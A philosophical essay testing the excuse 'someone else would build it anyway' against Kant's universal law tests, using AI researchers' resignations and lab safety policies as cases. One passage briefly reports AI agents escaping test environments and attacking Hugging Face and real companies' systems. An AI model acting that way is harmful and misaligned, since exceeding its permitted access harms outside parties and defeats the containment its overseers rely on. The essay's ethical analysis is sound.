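# Kant's Universal Law Tests and the Excuse That Someone Else Would Build It Anyway

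## Kant's two tests of a maxim

People who take jobs on dangerous technology projects often defend the choice by saying that the work would go ahead without them. Suppose an engineer is offered a job building an AI system that she thinks could cause a catastrophe. She wants the job, and she is fairly sure that another candidate will accept within the week if she turns it down. She takes it and tells a worried friend that someone else would have done the same work. People usually call an answer like hers an excuse. Stated generally, the excuse is that joining a dangerous project is acceptable because others would do the work anyway.

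Her position is not unusual. *Are AI Scientists Reliving The Past?* (Posner, 2026) compares the engineers racing to develop frontier AI while warning of its risks with the scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

One way to examine the excuse is to check whether another candidate really would have accepted the job and been as careful. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), the German philosopher Immanuel Kant proposed a different way to examine reasons for action. He would have the engineer state the principle she is acting on, imagine that everyone in her circumstances acts on it too, and see whether she can will that. Her excuse is about how little one refusal would change, while Kant wants her to think about what everyone does.

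### Maxims and the Formula of Universal Law

A maxim is the principle a person acts on, specifying what they will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose. Kant calls it a "subjective" principle, meaning that it belongs to a particular person and reflects their situation, often including their ignorance and inclinations. He contrasts it with a practical law, a principle that every rational being ought to act on. A maxim can therefore be bad. Everyone who acts deliberately has a maxim, even if they have never put it into words.

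The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E", where A is a type of act, C a type of circumstance and E an end. A maxim need not concern morality, as in "I will carry an umbrella when rain looks likely, in order to stay dry". Because the end is as much a part of the maxim as the act, two people who both lock the office door at six are acting on different maxims if one wants to protect the files and the other wants to shut out a colleague. In *Kant's Formula of Universal Law* (1985), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the tests check whether the reason in a maxim is sufficient for the action, so they cannot be applied if the reason is left out.

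Kant's Formula of Universal Law requires each of us to act only on a maxim of which "you can at the same time will that it become a universal law" (4:421, the volume and page in the Prussian Academy edition, which scholars use to cite Kant). A few lines later he restates it as a requirement to act as if your maxim were to become, through your will, a law of nature. He uses this second wording in his examples, and it is easier to work with. If a maxim were a law of nature, everyone in the relevant circumstances would act on it as regularly as unsupported objects fall. That imagined world is the universalized world.

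In the Formula, to will something is to choose it and commit oneself to bringing it about, which is more than wanting it. As Korsgaard points out, everyone has to reach the same conclusions about duty, so the Formula has to concern what a person can will without contradiction, whatever her tastes.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the philosophers Onora O'Neill and John Rawls, breaks the procedure into four steps. The first is to state the maxim, and the second is to recast it as a law of nature that governs all rational agents. The third is to ask whether the maxim is conceivable in a world with that law, and the fourth is to ask whether one could rationally will to act on it in such a world. The last two steps are Kant's two tests, and it is permissible to act on a maxim that passes both. If people cannot conceive of a maxim as a universal law without contradiction, the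 failure is called a contradiction in conception. If they can conceive of it as a universal law but cannot will it as one without contradiction, the failure is called a contradiction in will.

### The false promise

Kant illustrates the contradiction in conception with a man who needs money. The man knows that he will never be able to repay a loan and that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a set date. His maxim is roughly "When I think I am short of money, I will borrow it and promise to pay it back, although I know I never will."

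If this maxim were a law of nature, everyone who believed himself to be in need would make whatever promise would get him the money, with no intention of keeping it. Because people would always behave this way, everyone would know it. Lenders would not believe a promise to repay and would, as Kant puts it, "laugh about every such utterance as vain pretense", so nobody could get a loan by making one. The man's plan would therefore fail under the law he is trying to will, because it requires people to take promises seriously.

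Neither the maxim of the lying promise nor a world without promises is contradictory in itself. People make lying promises all the time, and some of them get the money. In 1803 the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel raised an objection of this kind to a related example of Kant's, in which a man considers keeping a deposit that someone has left with him. He argued that a system without deposits is consistent, so Kant had shown nothing unless he assumed that there ought to be deposits. Korsgaard answers that the contradiction lies in a person's using the practice while willing a world without it. This seems right, and it applies to promises too. McCarty (2017), in *The Contradictions*, makes the same point by noting that the borrower wills both that she borrows on a false promise when she needs money and that everyone does. Each is thinkable alone, but together they have her borrowing in a world where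 such borrowing is impossible.

Commentators disagree about whether this contradiction is strictly logical or is better described as the man defeating his own purpose, but they can agree that the maxim fails.

The result does not depend on predicting what the man's lie will do. Kant grants that lying may be imprudent, because people may stop trusting the liar and the lost trust may harm him more than the lie helped him. He also grants that lying may benefit the liar greatly. Neither possibility determines whether the lie is wrong. The man could truthfully say that one more broken promise will not end the practice of promising, but this would not justify his lie, because the objection to it does not assume otherwise. This has some bearing on the engineer, who also wants to defend her action on the grounds that it changes little.

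John Stuart Mill, the British utilitarian, thought Kant's procedure was a disguised appeal to consequences. He wrote that Kant shows only that if everybody adopted an immoral rule, the results would be ones nobody would choose. Korsgaard replies that this reading leaves the word "contradiction" with no meaning. One could restore a meaning by defining a rational being as one who opposes bad results, but the argument would then be circular, because the link between being rational and being moral is what Kant wants to establish. Mill's reading looks wrong for the false promise, at least, because the man's plan cannot work in the universalized world, even if everyone were happier without loans. Mill's suspicion is harder to dismiss in cases where the universalized world is possible and the difficulty lies in willing it.

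### Refusing to help

Kant's example of such a case is a man whose life is going well and who sees others struggling with hardships he could easily relieve. He wishes them no harm and won't take anything from them or envy them, but he doesn't want to help them. His maxim is to give no help to people in need, so that he can get on with his own life undisturbed.

Everyone could act on the man's policy of minding his own business and helping nobody. Kant says so, and even allows that humanity might do better under such a law than it does now, when people chatter about benevolence, occasionally practise it, and cheat each other whenever they can. A world in which nobody helps anybody is bleak but conceivable, and the man's policy would still work in it, so there is no contradiction in conception.

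Kant claims that the man still cannot will that world, because occasions could arise when he would need other people's love and sympathy, and a law from his own will would have robbed him of all hope of the help he wishes for. The argument is more than advice to be kind in case one needs a favour later, but it needs some premises that this passage leaves unstated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supplies them: each of us wills our own happiness by natural necessity, and anyone who wills an end, insofar as she is rational, also wills the necessary means available to her. Human beings cannot count on reaching their ends without ever needing help. So the man is already committed to having help available when he needs it, and he contradicts this by willing a law under which it never is.

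The man fails the test even if his actual neighbours are generous people who would rescue him however he behaved, so that his selfishness does him no harm. He has to will a law for a world that he himself lives in, and in that world his neighbours would not be generous.

The argument against refusing help rests on the fact that no human being can be sure of never needing help. The false promise fails more directly, because the man's own plan depends on the trust in promises that the universal law would destroy. Refusing help conflicts only with something else the man wills, or must will if he is rational. Much of the difficulty in applying the contradiction in will test to new cases comes from having to say what that something else is.

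### Strict and wide duty

Kant ties the two failures to two kinds of duty at 4:424. A maxim with a contradiction in conception conflicts with strict duty, which requires or forbids particular conduct. A maxim with only a contradiction in will conflicts with wide duty, which sets an end and leaves latitude in how to pursue it. Kant also calls strict duty narrow or unremitting, and wide duty meritorious.

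The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the Kant scholar Thomas Hill, distinguishes strict from wide duties by their form. Strict duties require that one always or never do a certain kind of thing, while wide duties require that one do a certain kind of thing sometimes and to some extent. So the borrower may never make his false promise, however badly he needs the money. The comfortable man may turn down a particular request for help, perhaps because he is already helping someone else, or because he is tired and it is a small matter. He may also choose whom to help, when and how much, but he may not adopt a policy of never helping, which is the maxim that failed. Still, it can be hard to say what a wide duty demands of a given person on a given day.

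The engineer's duty therefore depends on how her maxim fails, if it does. If the failure is a contradiction in conception, she has a strict duty not to act on the maxim, and neither the salary nor the interest of the work exempts her. If it is only a contradiction in will, her duty on Kant's scheme is a wide one, and she may be able to reply that she serves the relevant end in some other way.

In the same passage, Kant says that people who knowingly break a duty want the opposite rule to stay in force for people in general but make an exception for themselves, perhaps "only for this once". He adds that such exceptions seem to the people who make them "insignificant and forced upon us". The engineer similarly says that her own part makes no difference and that the system is coming whether she likes it or not. This alone does not show that she is breaking a duty, because she may sincerely think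 that anybody in her position would be entitled to join for the same reason. She would then be asking for no exception, and the question would be whether she can really will what she says she is content with.

### Justification and excuse

The engineer's answer usually isn't an excuse in the strict sense, though people call it one. Philosophers still start from the distinction Austin (1961) drew in *A Plea for Excuses*, that someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, while someone who offers an excuse denies responsibility for it. The legal philosopher R. A. Duff, in *Excuses, Moral and Legal*, says that a person with a justification did not act against the balance of reasons that bore on her situation, while a person with an excuse did, but it would be unfair to blame her for it. If I damage your property because that is the only way to prevent some much greater harm,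 I am justified. If I do it under a threat that nobody could reasonably expect me to resist, I may have only an excuse.

Duff departs from Austin on one point, which seems an improvement. Someone who pleads an excuse accepts responsibility, in the sense that the act is hers to answer for, but denies that she is to blame. The exceptions are cases such as insanity, where the person was not a responsible agent at all. An excuse in the strict sense is therefore a plea that the agent is not to blame for something she had conclusive reason not to do.

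The word "excuse" causes confusion because, as Duff observes, people also use it broadly for anything that clears someone of blame. A student's "excuse" for missing a class may be that he was ill in bed, but unless the illness completely incapacitated him, this is really a justification, since the rules permit ill students to stay away. English law also uses the word broadly. The Criminal Damage Act 1971 covers damage done "without lawful excuse", and the lawful excuses include justifications.

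"Someone else would do it" is normally a justification, though it is called an excuse in the broad sense of the word. The engineer says that taking the job was all right because refusing it would have achieved nothing. She doesn't say that she was under unbearable pressure or didn't know what the company was building. Someone in her place who offered a real excuse, for instance that he had a family to support and was too frightened of unemployment to think straight, would be conceding that he ought to have refused.

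Kant's tests apply more directly to the engineer's answer than to his. They test whether a person may act on a maxim, and she claims that she may act on hers. Someone who pleads only fear no longer makes that claim, so the remaining question is whether it is fair to blame him.

Duff mentions an unsettled dispute about whether an action's justification depends on the reasons for which the person acted or only on the reasons available to her. This matters in the borrower's case. His maxim fails, which rules out getting money by a lying promise but not borrowing money, since he could tell the lender the truth about his prospects and ask anyway. The engineer's maxim also joins an act to a reason, and someone else might do the same act for a different reason.

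The excuse therefore raises two questions. If everyone in the engineer's position joined, would the resulting world be incoherent, like a world of universal false promising, or would it be conceivable but impossible for a rational person to will? And if her maxim fails either test, is the work itself wrong, or only the reason she gave for doing it?

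## Stating the excuse as a maxim

Kant's tests apply to maxims, and the engineer has not yet given her friend one. When she says that someone else would have done the same work, she describes her circumstances but not what she hoped to get by taking the job.

People who give this excuse for real projects often leave the same gap. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, who pioneered some of the techniques behind systems such as ChatGPT, left Google and gave an interview to the New York Times, which Putney Post (2023) reprinted. He said that part of him now regretted his life's work and that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have". Fortune (2023) reported that he worried bad actors would use AI for bad things and found it hard to see how to prevent them.

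Hinton was looking back, and a thought that consoles someone afterwards need not be the principle he acted on at the time. But suppose a researcher uses his words today about a project she is about to join. Her act is joining, and her circumstance is that somebody else would do the work if she did not. Her purpose could be to earn the pay, to do the work more carefully than whoever would take her place, or to help her country get the technology before a hostile one does. Her words fit all of these purposes equally well.

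Korsgaard's version of the test requires the researcher to state her purpose. On Korsgaard's reading, the contradiction in a bad maxim is practical, meaning that the agent's own purpose would fail if everyone acted on the maxim, as the lying borrower's would. If the researcher wants pay, the test is whether she could still get it if everyone in her circumstances joined. If she wants to make the outcome less bad, the test is whether it would still be less bad if they all joined. The answer may depend on which purpose she has.

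She could also describe the same act more broadly, as taking a job, or more narrowly, as tuning one model at one company. Since the result may depend on the description, it seems fairest to use the one people actually give when they defend themselves, which is joining or building something dangerous.

### Four maxims

Not every reason for building a dangerous technology involves the excuse. Down To Earth gives three reasons why AI companies carry on despite believing that AI could cause human extinction. Some people in the companies think the benefits outweigh the risks. Some think that nobody can learn to make dangerous AI safe without building it first, much as engineers cannot fully test a spacecraft on the ground. Either belief would give someone a reason to build even if nobody else was going to. Only the third reason, the race between companies and between countries, depends on what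 others would do.

People who rely on what others would do seem mostly to act on one of four maxims. Each row of the table reads across as a sentence.

| Maxim | Purpose | Act | Circumstance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | To get pay, standing or interesting work, | I will join a dangerous project | when it would go ahead just as well without me. |
| Safer-hands | To make the outcome less bad, | I will join a dangerous project | when my place would otherwise go to someone less careful. |
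| Race | To keep rivals from getting there first, | I will build a dangerous technology | when they would build it anyway. |
| Reciprocal | To lower the danger without giving others the lead, | I will stop building a dangerous technology, or continue, | depending on whether the others stop. |

The engineer's maxim, as she has described her situation, is the gain maxim. She wants the job, and the fact that another candidate would take it removes what would otherwise be an objection. People rarely admit to this maxim in public. It need not be greedy, since the gain can be satisfied curiosity as well as money. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, said that the deep things in science "are found because it was possible to find them". The remark may reflect a scientist's interest in a problem for its own sake, although he was speaking of science in general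 and not explaining why he took the post.

The word "anyway" has a different role in the other maxims. A person who joins to keep out someone less careful, or builds to stay ahead of a rival, would lose her reason if nobody else were going to do the work. The engineer already wants to do the work, and the fact that someone else would do it only makes it acceptable to her. This suggests a rough test of which maxim people are acting on, which is to ask what they would do if the facts changed. Someone who would stay even if her replacement were just as careful is not acting on the safer-hands maxim, even if she says she is.

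### Safer hands

Jacob Coxon seems to have acted on something like the safer-hands maxim, at least in choosing an employer. In 2026 he left OpenAI for its competitor Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. According to Philbrick (2026), in *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?*, he moved because Anthropic had a reputation for caring more about safety. He quit in September, before his stock options vested (Kim, *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way*). He wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

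The forfeited options are some evidence that money had not kept him there, but they do not show that leaving was right. The safer-hands maxim gives a person grounds to leave once she concludes that her presence does not make the outcome less bad. Coxon complained about the conduct of both companies, which a careful researcher in one team may be unable to change. His successor could still be less careful. Down To Earth expects companies simply to replace staff who quit over safety, and anyone acting on the safer-hands maxim would want to know who the replacements are.

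Some of Coxon's former colleagues agreed with him about the danger and stayed. Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment* collects several of their replies. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to reliably do what people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. Drake Thomas, who works on risk and safety there, wrote that "I would burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival. Thomas is in effect saying what he would do if the facts changed, and denying that he is acting on the gain maxim. His answer sounds sincere, but it is hypothetical, whereas Coxon actually gave something up.

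Others have joined because of the danger. Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, then announced that he was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Daalder, in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, notes that Tsimerman had earlier co-written a paper classifying the ways AI might kill most or all of humanity. The engineer would be building the system, while Tsimerman would be trying to make it safer. Whether these are separate projects depends on how much the safety work helps the company build faster, and nobody has settled this.

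People also leave AI companies for reasons that have little to do with the excuse. Down To Earth reports that Alex Turner left Google DeepMind after it permitted "killer drones", so he objected to one use of the technology. Mrinank Sharma, whom the magazine describes as Anthropic's safety chief, left earlier in 2026.

Coxon also said that his industry keeps going because people are racing and have not truly taken in what is at stake. If he is right that they have not taken in the stakes, many people in the industry are not acting on any of the four maxims, because each describes the project as dangerous. Kant allows that a maxim can reflect a person's ignorance. Someone who never really believed in the danger is acting on a maxim about an ordinary job, and will pass or fail Kant's tests on that basis. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) finds the same state of mind in himself.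 He writes that he has worried about superintelligent AI since 2015, but that the idea that it will really happen has not meaningfully affected his choices.

### Racing a rival

Tallarita focuses mainly on the atomic bomb, using Richard Rhodes's history of its making to find out why scientists kept building something they knew could be catastrophic. The clearest statement of the race maxim he found is in a memorandum that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists working in Birmingham, wrote in 1940 on the possibility of a "super-bomb". They warned that Britain probably could not use it without killing large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable as a British weapon. But they added that Germany might be developing one too, and that no shelter would protect people against it. "The most effective reply would be a counter-threat with a similar weapon," they wrote.

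Frisch and Peierls fit the race maxim only roughly. They wanted Britain to have an answer to a German bomb, and a counter-threat may work even for the side that gets the bomb second. Their claim was also weaker than the one in the maxim, since they called German work on the bomb "quite conceivable", not certain.

James Chadwick, a Nobel laureate in physics, was surer. He recalled realizing in the spring of 1941 that a nuclear bomb was "not only possible—it was inevitable", and that some country would soon act on ideas that everybody was bound to have. He had many sleepless nights and began taking sleeping pills. In 1943 he became head of the British mission to the Manhattan Project. Tallarita remarks that if the bomb, or a superintelligent AI, is inevitable, there is no point in asking whether one should build it. This does not seem to follow, because Chadwick could be certain that some country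 would build the bomb and still have to decide whether to help, and for what purpose.

People in the AI industry often state the race maxim and the safer-hands maxim together. Daalder, who has written about weapons and arms control for decades, thinks that the people who understand AI best are building it because "they're afraid someone else will build it first". Down To Earth describes the companies as reasoning that someone will get there anyway, so it is better to arrive first as the responsible one. The two maxims recommend different actions if the rival is the more careful builder. A company that cared only about the outcome would then have reason to let the rival win, so a company that still wanted to win would be acting on the race maxim, and its talk of responsibility would be irrelevant.

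### Company policies that depend on competitors

People usually state the reciprocal maxim as "I will stop building a dangerous technology if the others stop, and continue if they do not". It suits companies and governments better than individual engineers, because companies and governments can say in advance what they will do if their competitors hold back. Two leading AI companies have done something close to this in writing.

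Before February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risks from its models committed the company to reducing those risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic says it dropped this approach because of a collective action problem, where no single party can secure the result that everyone needs. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore publishes recommendations for the whole industry alongside its own plans, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

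An appendix, which Anthropic introduced with version 3.0 in February, lists what the company will do in three situations.

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and deployment as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
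- If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety, Anthropic will "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and will delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay anything.

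The commitment to match careful competitors is the first half of the reciprocal maxim. The commitment that applies when Anthropic is ahead is closer to the race maxim, because Anthropic would hold back while a delay could not cost it the lead, whether or not competitors had stopped or promised anything. The company leaves open the second half of the reciprocal maxim, continuing if the others do not stop, but does not commit to it. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

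Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was blunter, telling Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer). The change may be smaller than it looks. In the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone who had pushed for the rewrite points out that earlier versions also let the company revise key commitments if other developers were not keeping to similar ones. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* mentions a second justification for the change. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger a pause or very costly safeguards, so the company had an incentive not to declare it. Anthropic would have had this reason to change the policy even without competitors.

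OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. For "Critical" capabilities, it also requires safeguards during development. An April 2025 update added that if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", then "we may adjust our requirements". To do so, OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, assess that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

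OpenAI told reporters on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still directed readers to the 2025 update.

The clause lets OpenAI loosen its rules because a competitor has, so it belongs with the "continue if they do not" half of the reciprocal maxim. But its conditions limit it a good deal. OpenAI may never fall to the competitor's level or add meaningfully to the total risk, so it has promised to remain safer than the competitor even when it loosens its rules. The value of that promise depends on who judges whether the conditions hold, and under the published wording OpenAI does.

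The purpose in the reciprocal maxim also needs to be stated carefully, because a company can have more than one reason to avoid giving others the lead. Anthropic's stated reason is that the others may be less careful. In *People must remain in control of the future* (November 2026), OpenAI asks for shared safety standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage". A disadvantage may matter because a weakened company can do less for safety, or because it earns less. If the concern is earnings, the reciprocal maxim shares much of its purpose with the gain maxim.

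Companies have also asked for ways for everyone to slow down together. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that developers commit to common limits on capability, which nobody would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches an agreed milestone. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign that any other developer had agreed. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry to "pace the frontier" in an essay of 12 September. Down To Earth says that hundreds of employees had signed a call for a slowdown in July. Someone who signs such a call and keeps working is acting consistently with the reciprocal maxim, because she is willing to slow down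 if the others do.

The companies' actions in the autumn of 2026 went somewhat beyond the maxim. OpenAI says that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Both companies therefore held back without waiting for their competitors, but neither announced that it would do so indefinitely. The reciprocal maxim may describe their policy on long or expensive pauses better than their policy on short ones.

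### What "anyway" claims

All four maxims include a claim about what other people would do, and the word "anyway" combines several claims: that the project would exist without the person deciding, that it would move as fast, and that it would be as dangerous. Any of them can be true while the others are false, and the evidence for each is different.

**The project would exist.** For a single engineer at a large AI company, this is very likely true. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are all building frontier systems, American politicians worry about losing to China, and the resignations of 2024 and 2026 have not ended any company's programme. The claim is less secure about a rival whose work people cannot see. Frisch and Peierls had to guess about Germany, which decided against a full bomb programme in 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that there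 was no German bomb to race against. AI companies can see more of each other's work because they sell it, but OpenAI says it makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". This is especially serious for the reciprocal maxim, because a company cannot act on it without knowing whether the others have stopped.

**It would move as fast.** This is more doubtful, partly because of the companies' own policies. If the leading company stops, the others take about the length of its lead to reach the same point. When Anthropic promises to delay for as long as it has a significant lead, it assumes that stopping would sometimes slow the whole frontier.

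For one employee the effect is much smaller, but it may not be zero. A company is likely to offer the most money to people it thinks would be hard to replace, so an engineer with an unusually good offer has some reason to doubt that the project would go just as well without her. But the Straits Times reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. The more of the research AI systems do, the less any one person's absence should slow it. The finding also makes the decisions of the people in charge matter more, since they choose when to use a new model to help develop the next one.

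Coxon's verdict on both his employers supports the claim that what someone else built would be as dangerous, and so do the events of the summer of 2026. OpenAI revealed that one of its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Anthropic has a reputation for safety, but Daalder writes that it then checked its own logs and disclosed that its models had broken out three times and attacked real companies' systems. Hubinger goes further. He thinks that the industry's more careful people may not be careful enough, and wrote that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

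There is also evidence that it matters who does the work. Anthropic says that during its delay it moved more staff to security and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These self-reported figures do not show how serious the issues were, but a developer that had not delayed might have left them in place. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally also depends on some developers being worse than others. The company fears a situation in which it pauses while others continue without strong protections. It concedes that this "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

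The gain maxim and the safer-hands maxim require opposite claims about whether the engineer's presence makes the project less dangerous. If she wants the job for its own sake, she has to say that the project would be just as dangerous without her. If she joins to make the outcome less bad, she has to say that it would be more dangerous without her. People defending their work often say both, that their presence makes no difference and that it is better to have someone like them on the inside. The first claim is false if the replacement would be less careful, and the second is false if the replacement would be equally careful. The claim a person would give up under pressure is probably a better guide to her maxim than the order in which she makes the two claims.

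## Imagining a world where everyone acts on the excuse

To test the gain maxim, the engineer has to imagine that, as if by a law of nature, people always join when they want such work and can say that the project would go ahead just as well without them. She may object that this will never happen and that her taking the job won't make anyone else take one.

Kant would agree with her. A man who secretly allows himself to deceive knows that "it does not follow that everyone else does so", as Kant writes in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (5:69). Someone who shows no compassion when nobody is looking knows that other people may still be kind to him. Kant thinks both should still compare their maxims with a universal law. He calls the law of nature a "type" of the moral law, meaning a model to judge by. Nobody can observe a moral law at work, but everyone knows what it means for a law of nature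 to hold without exception, and Kant borrows only that feature. He says a maxim that could not hold in that way is morally impossible.

In the same passage, Kant warns against basing good and evil on consequences found in experience. So the engineer cannot escape his test by showing that nobody will copy her.

The engineer has to decide what the imagined world contains without predicting what others will do. Kleingeld (2017) argues in *Contradiction and Kant's Formula of Universal Law* that we should construct this world from the content of the maxim alone, including whatever follows necessarily and immediately from everyone's acting on it and leaving out what would probably happen over time. The engineer need not forecast, for example, how governments would respond to a rush of applicants. Kleingeld adds that Kant assumes people in the imagined world know about the law, as the lenders do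 in his false promise example.

The gain maxim raises a difficulty that the umbrella maxim does not. The circumstance in the umbrella maxim is rain, which falls however many people carry umbrellas. The engineer's circumstance consists of other people's choices, and in the universalized world her maxim governs those choices too. She may be right that the project would go ahead without her in the actual world, but she still has to work out whether it would in the universalized one.

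### A hundred people and a project that needs ten

Suppose a hundred people could join a project that will go ahead if at least ten of them do, and not otherwise. Extra people make no difference. All hundred would like the work but think the project is dangerous, and none has any other reason to join. Each will join if the project would go ahead without her and stay out if it wouldn't.

The project would go ahead without any one person if at least ten of the other ninety-nine join. So the claim "it would go ahead without me" is true for everyone if all hundred join, and false for everyone if nobody does.

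If exactly ten people join, each has only nine colleagues and the project would collapse without any one of them, so the claim that someone else would build it anyway is false for every member. The claim is true for each of the ninety outsiders, because ten others are already building it, so only people who have not joined could use the excuse.

| Number who join | The claim, made by a member | The claim, made by an outsider | What people acting on the maxim do next |
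|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (no members) | False | Everyone stays out |
| 1 to 9 | False | False | Members leave |
| 10 | False | True | Members leave and outsiders join |
| 11 to 99 | True | True | Outsiders join |
| 100 | True | (no outsiders) | Everyone stays |

Only two of these situations are stable: the empty world, where nobody joins, and the full world, where everyone does. With ten members, the outcome depends on who moves first. If a member leaves, nine remain, the claim becomes false for everyone, and the others leave too. If an outsider joins first, there are eleven members, the claim becomes true for everyone, and the remaining outsiders follow. A hundred people with the same maxim and the same wishes can therefore end up in either world.

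It seems right to test the engineer's maxim in the full world rather than the empty one. Someone might defend her by pointing out that in the empty world everyone accepts her maxim and nobody builds anything dangerous, so the maxim seems harmless. The law does hold there, because nobody is in the circumstance it covers. But Kant has a person imagine her proposed action taking place in a system of nature "of which you were yourself a part", and the engineer proposes to join. He does the same with the false promise, imagining a world that contains people in need of money, although his borrower's maxim would also do no harm in a world where nobody was ever short of it. This does not settle whether either world contains a contradiction.

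The empty world, where no one joins the project, still matters because it shows why the excuse is true in the full world, where everyone joins. In the full world, each person is right that the project would go ahead without her. But it would not go ahead if none of them joined, and they all joined because of the excuse, so they make it true by acting on it.

A looser version of the excuse, that one person's choice makes no difference, is true in both worlds. In the empty world, one person joining alone would not start the project. In this example, a person's choice decides whether the project happens only if exactly nine of the others join. So the engineer may be right that her choice makes no difference, but that would also be true if nobody were building anything.

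Unlike the project imagined here, real projects have a limited number of places, so a hundred people cannot all join a team of ten. The arithmetic stays the same if we count people who would accept an offer instead of people who join. If all hundred would accept, each of the ten who get the job can say that somebody else would have taken it, but if only ten would accept, none of them can. The excuse therefore works only if there are more willing people than places.

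The other difference is that real projects rarely have a sharp threshold. Suppose that every person beyond the tenth brings the finish forward by a day. In the full world, each person can say that the project would have gone ahead almost as well without her, since she saved only a day. But the ninety extra people together saved ninety days. If the danger is greater when there is less time to prepare for it, each of them added to the danger, which would not be true if the project would have gone ahead just as well without her.

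### When the excuse would be true anyway

Now suppose that ten of the hundred are enthusiasts who would join whatever the others did, perhaps because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. The empty world is then no longer possible. For each of the other ninety, the project would go ahead without her even if the remaining eighty-nine refused, so all ninety act on their maxim and join.

In both cases, an observer would see a hundred people at work, each correctly saying that the project did not need her. The cases differ in what would happen if everyone who relies on the excuse stopped relying on it. The project would end in the original example, so the excuse there is self-fulfilling, but it would continue in the case with ten enthusiasts, so there the excuse is independently true.

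One person can make the difference. If there are only nine enthusiasts, the ninety can stay out and the project will not happen, because it needs ten people. An outsider who joined would be the tenth member, so she could not say that the project would have gone ahead without her. But a world where everyone joins is also stable with nine enthusiasts. Once the ninety have joined, the project would go ahead without any one of them, so the excuse is true, again only because they use it.

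Frontier AI companies seem to employ people of both kinds. There may be enough enthusiasts to keep the projects going, but nobody seems to have counted them. The engineer could be right that the system would be built without her, but wrong to assume that it would still be built if everyone who reasons as she does refused to work on it.

People also act on their beliefs about others, which may be false. If enough scientists join a project because they think it is inevitable, as Chadwick thought the bomb was, they can make it happen when it otherwise would not have. It is hard to establish whether physicists in the 1940s did this, since many of them had other strong reasons to want the bomb before Germany had it.

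### The contrast with the false promise

Universal use has the opposite effect on the false promise. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that false promisers rely on trust, which would be destroyed if everyone made false promises. The borrower therefore needs most people not to do what he does, whereas the engineer in the full world needs at least ten of the others to do what she does.

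Public knowledge also ruins the borrower's plan but gives the engineer better grounds for her excuse. Now she is only fairly sure that another candidate will accept, whereas in the imagined world she would know that everyone in her position joins.

Korsgaard gives a reason to expect a difference like this. Promising is a practice, and a practice exists only because people generally acknowledge and follow its rules. If everyone breaks the rules, people stop using the practice and find another way to achieve its purpose. Killing is a natural action, and a natural action depends only on the laws of nature, so no amount of killing could make killing impossible. Korsgaard discusses a mother who kills a child that cries more than average at night, to get enough sleep. Everyone could act on that maxim and it would still work, although the killing is plainly wrong.

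Joining a dangerous project has elements of both kinds of action. Building the technology depends on the laws of nature, while taking the job depends on the practice of employment. The engineer follows the rules of that practice without abusing them, so employment could survive her maxim as a universal law, unless the technology destroyed the society that employs people. But the survival of the practice does not show that the maxim is acceptable, as Korsgaard's case of the mother makes clear.

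### Companies that fear their rivals

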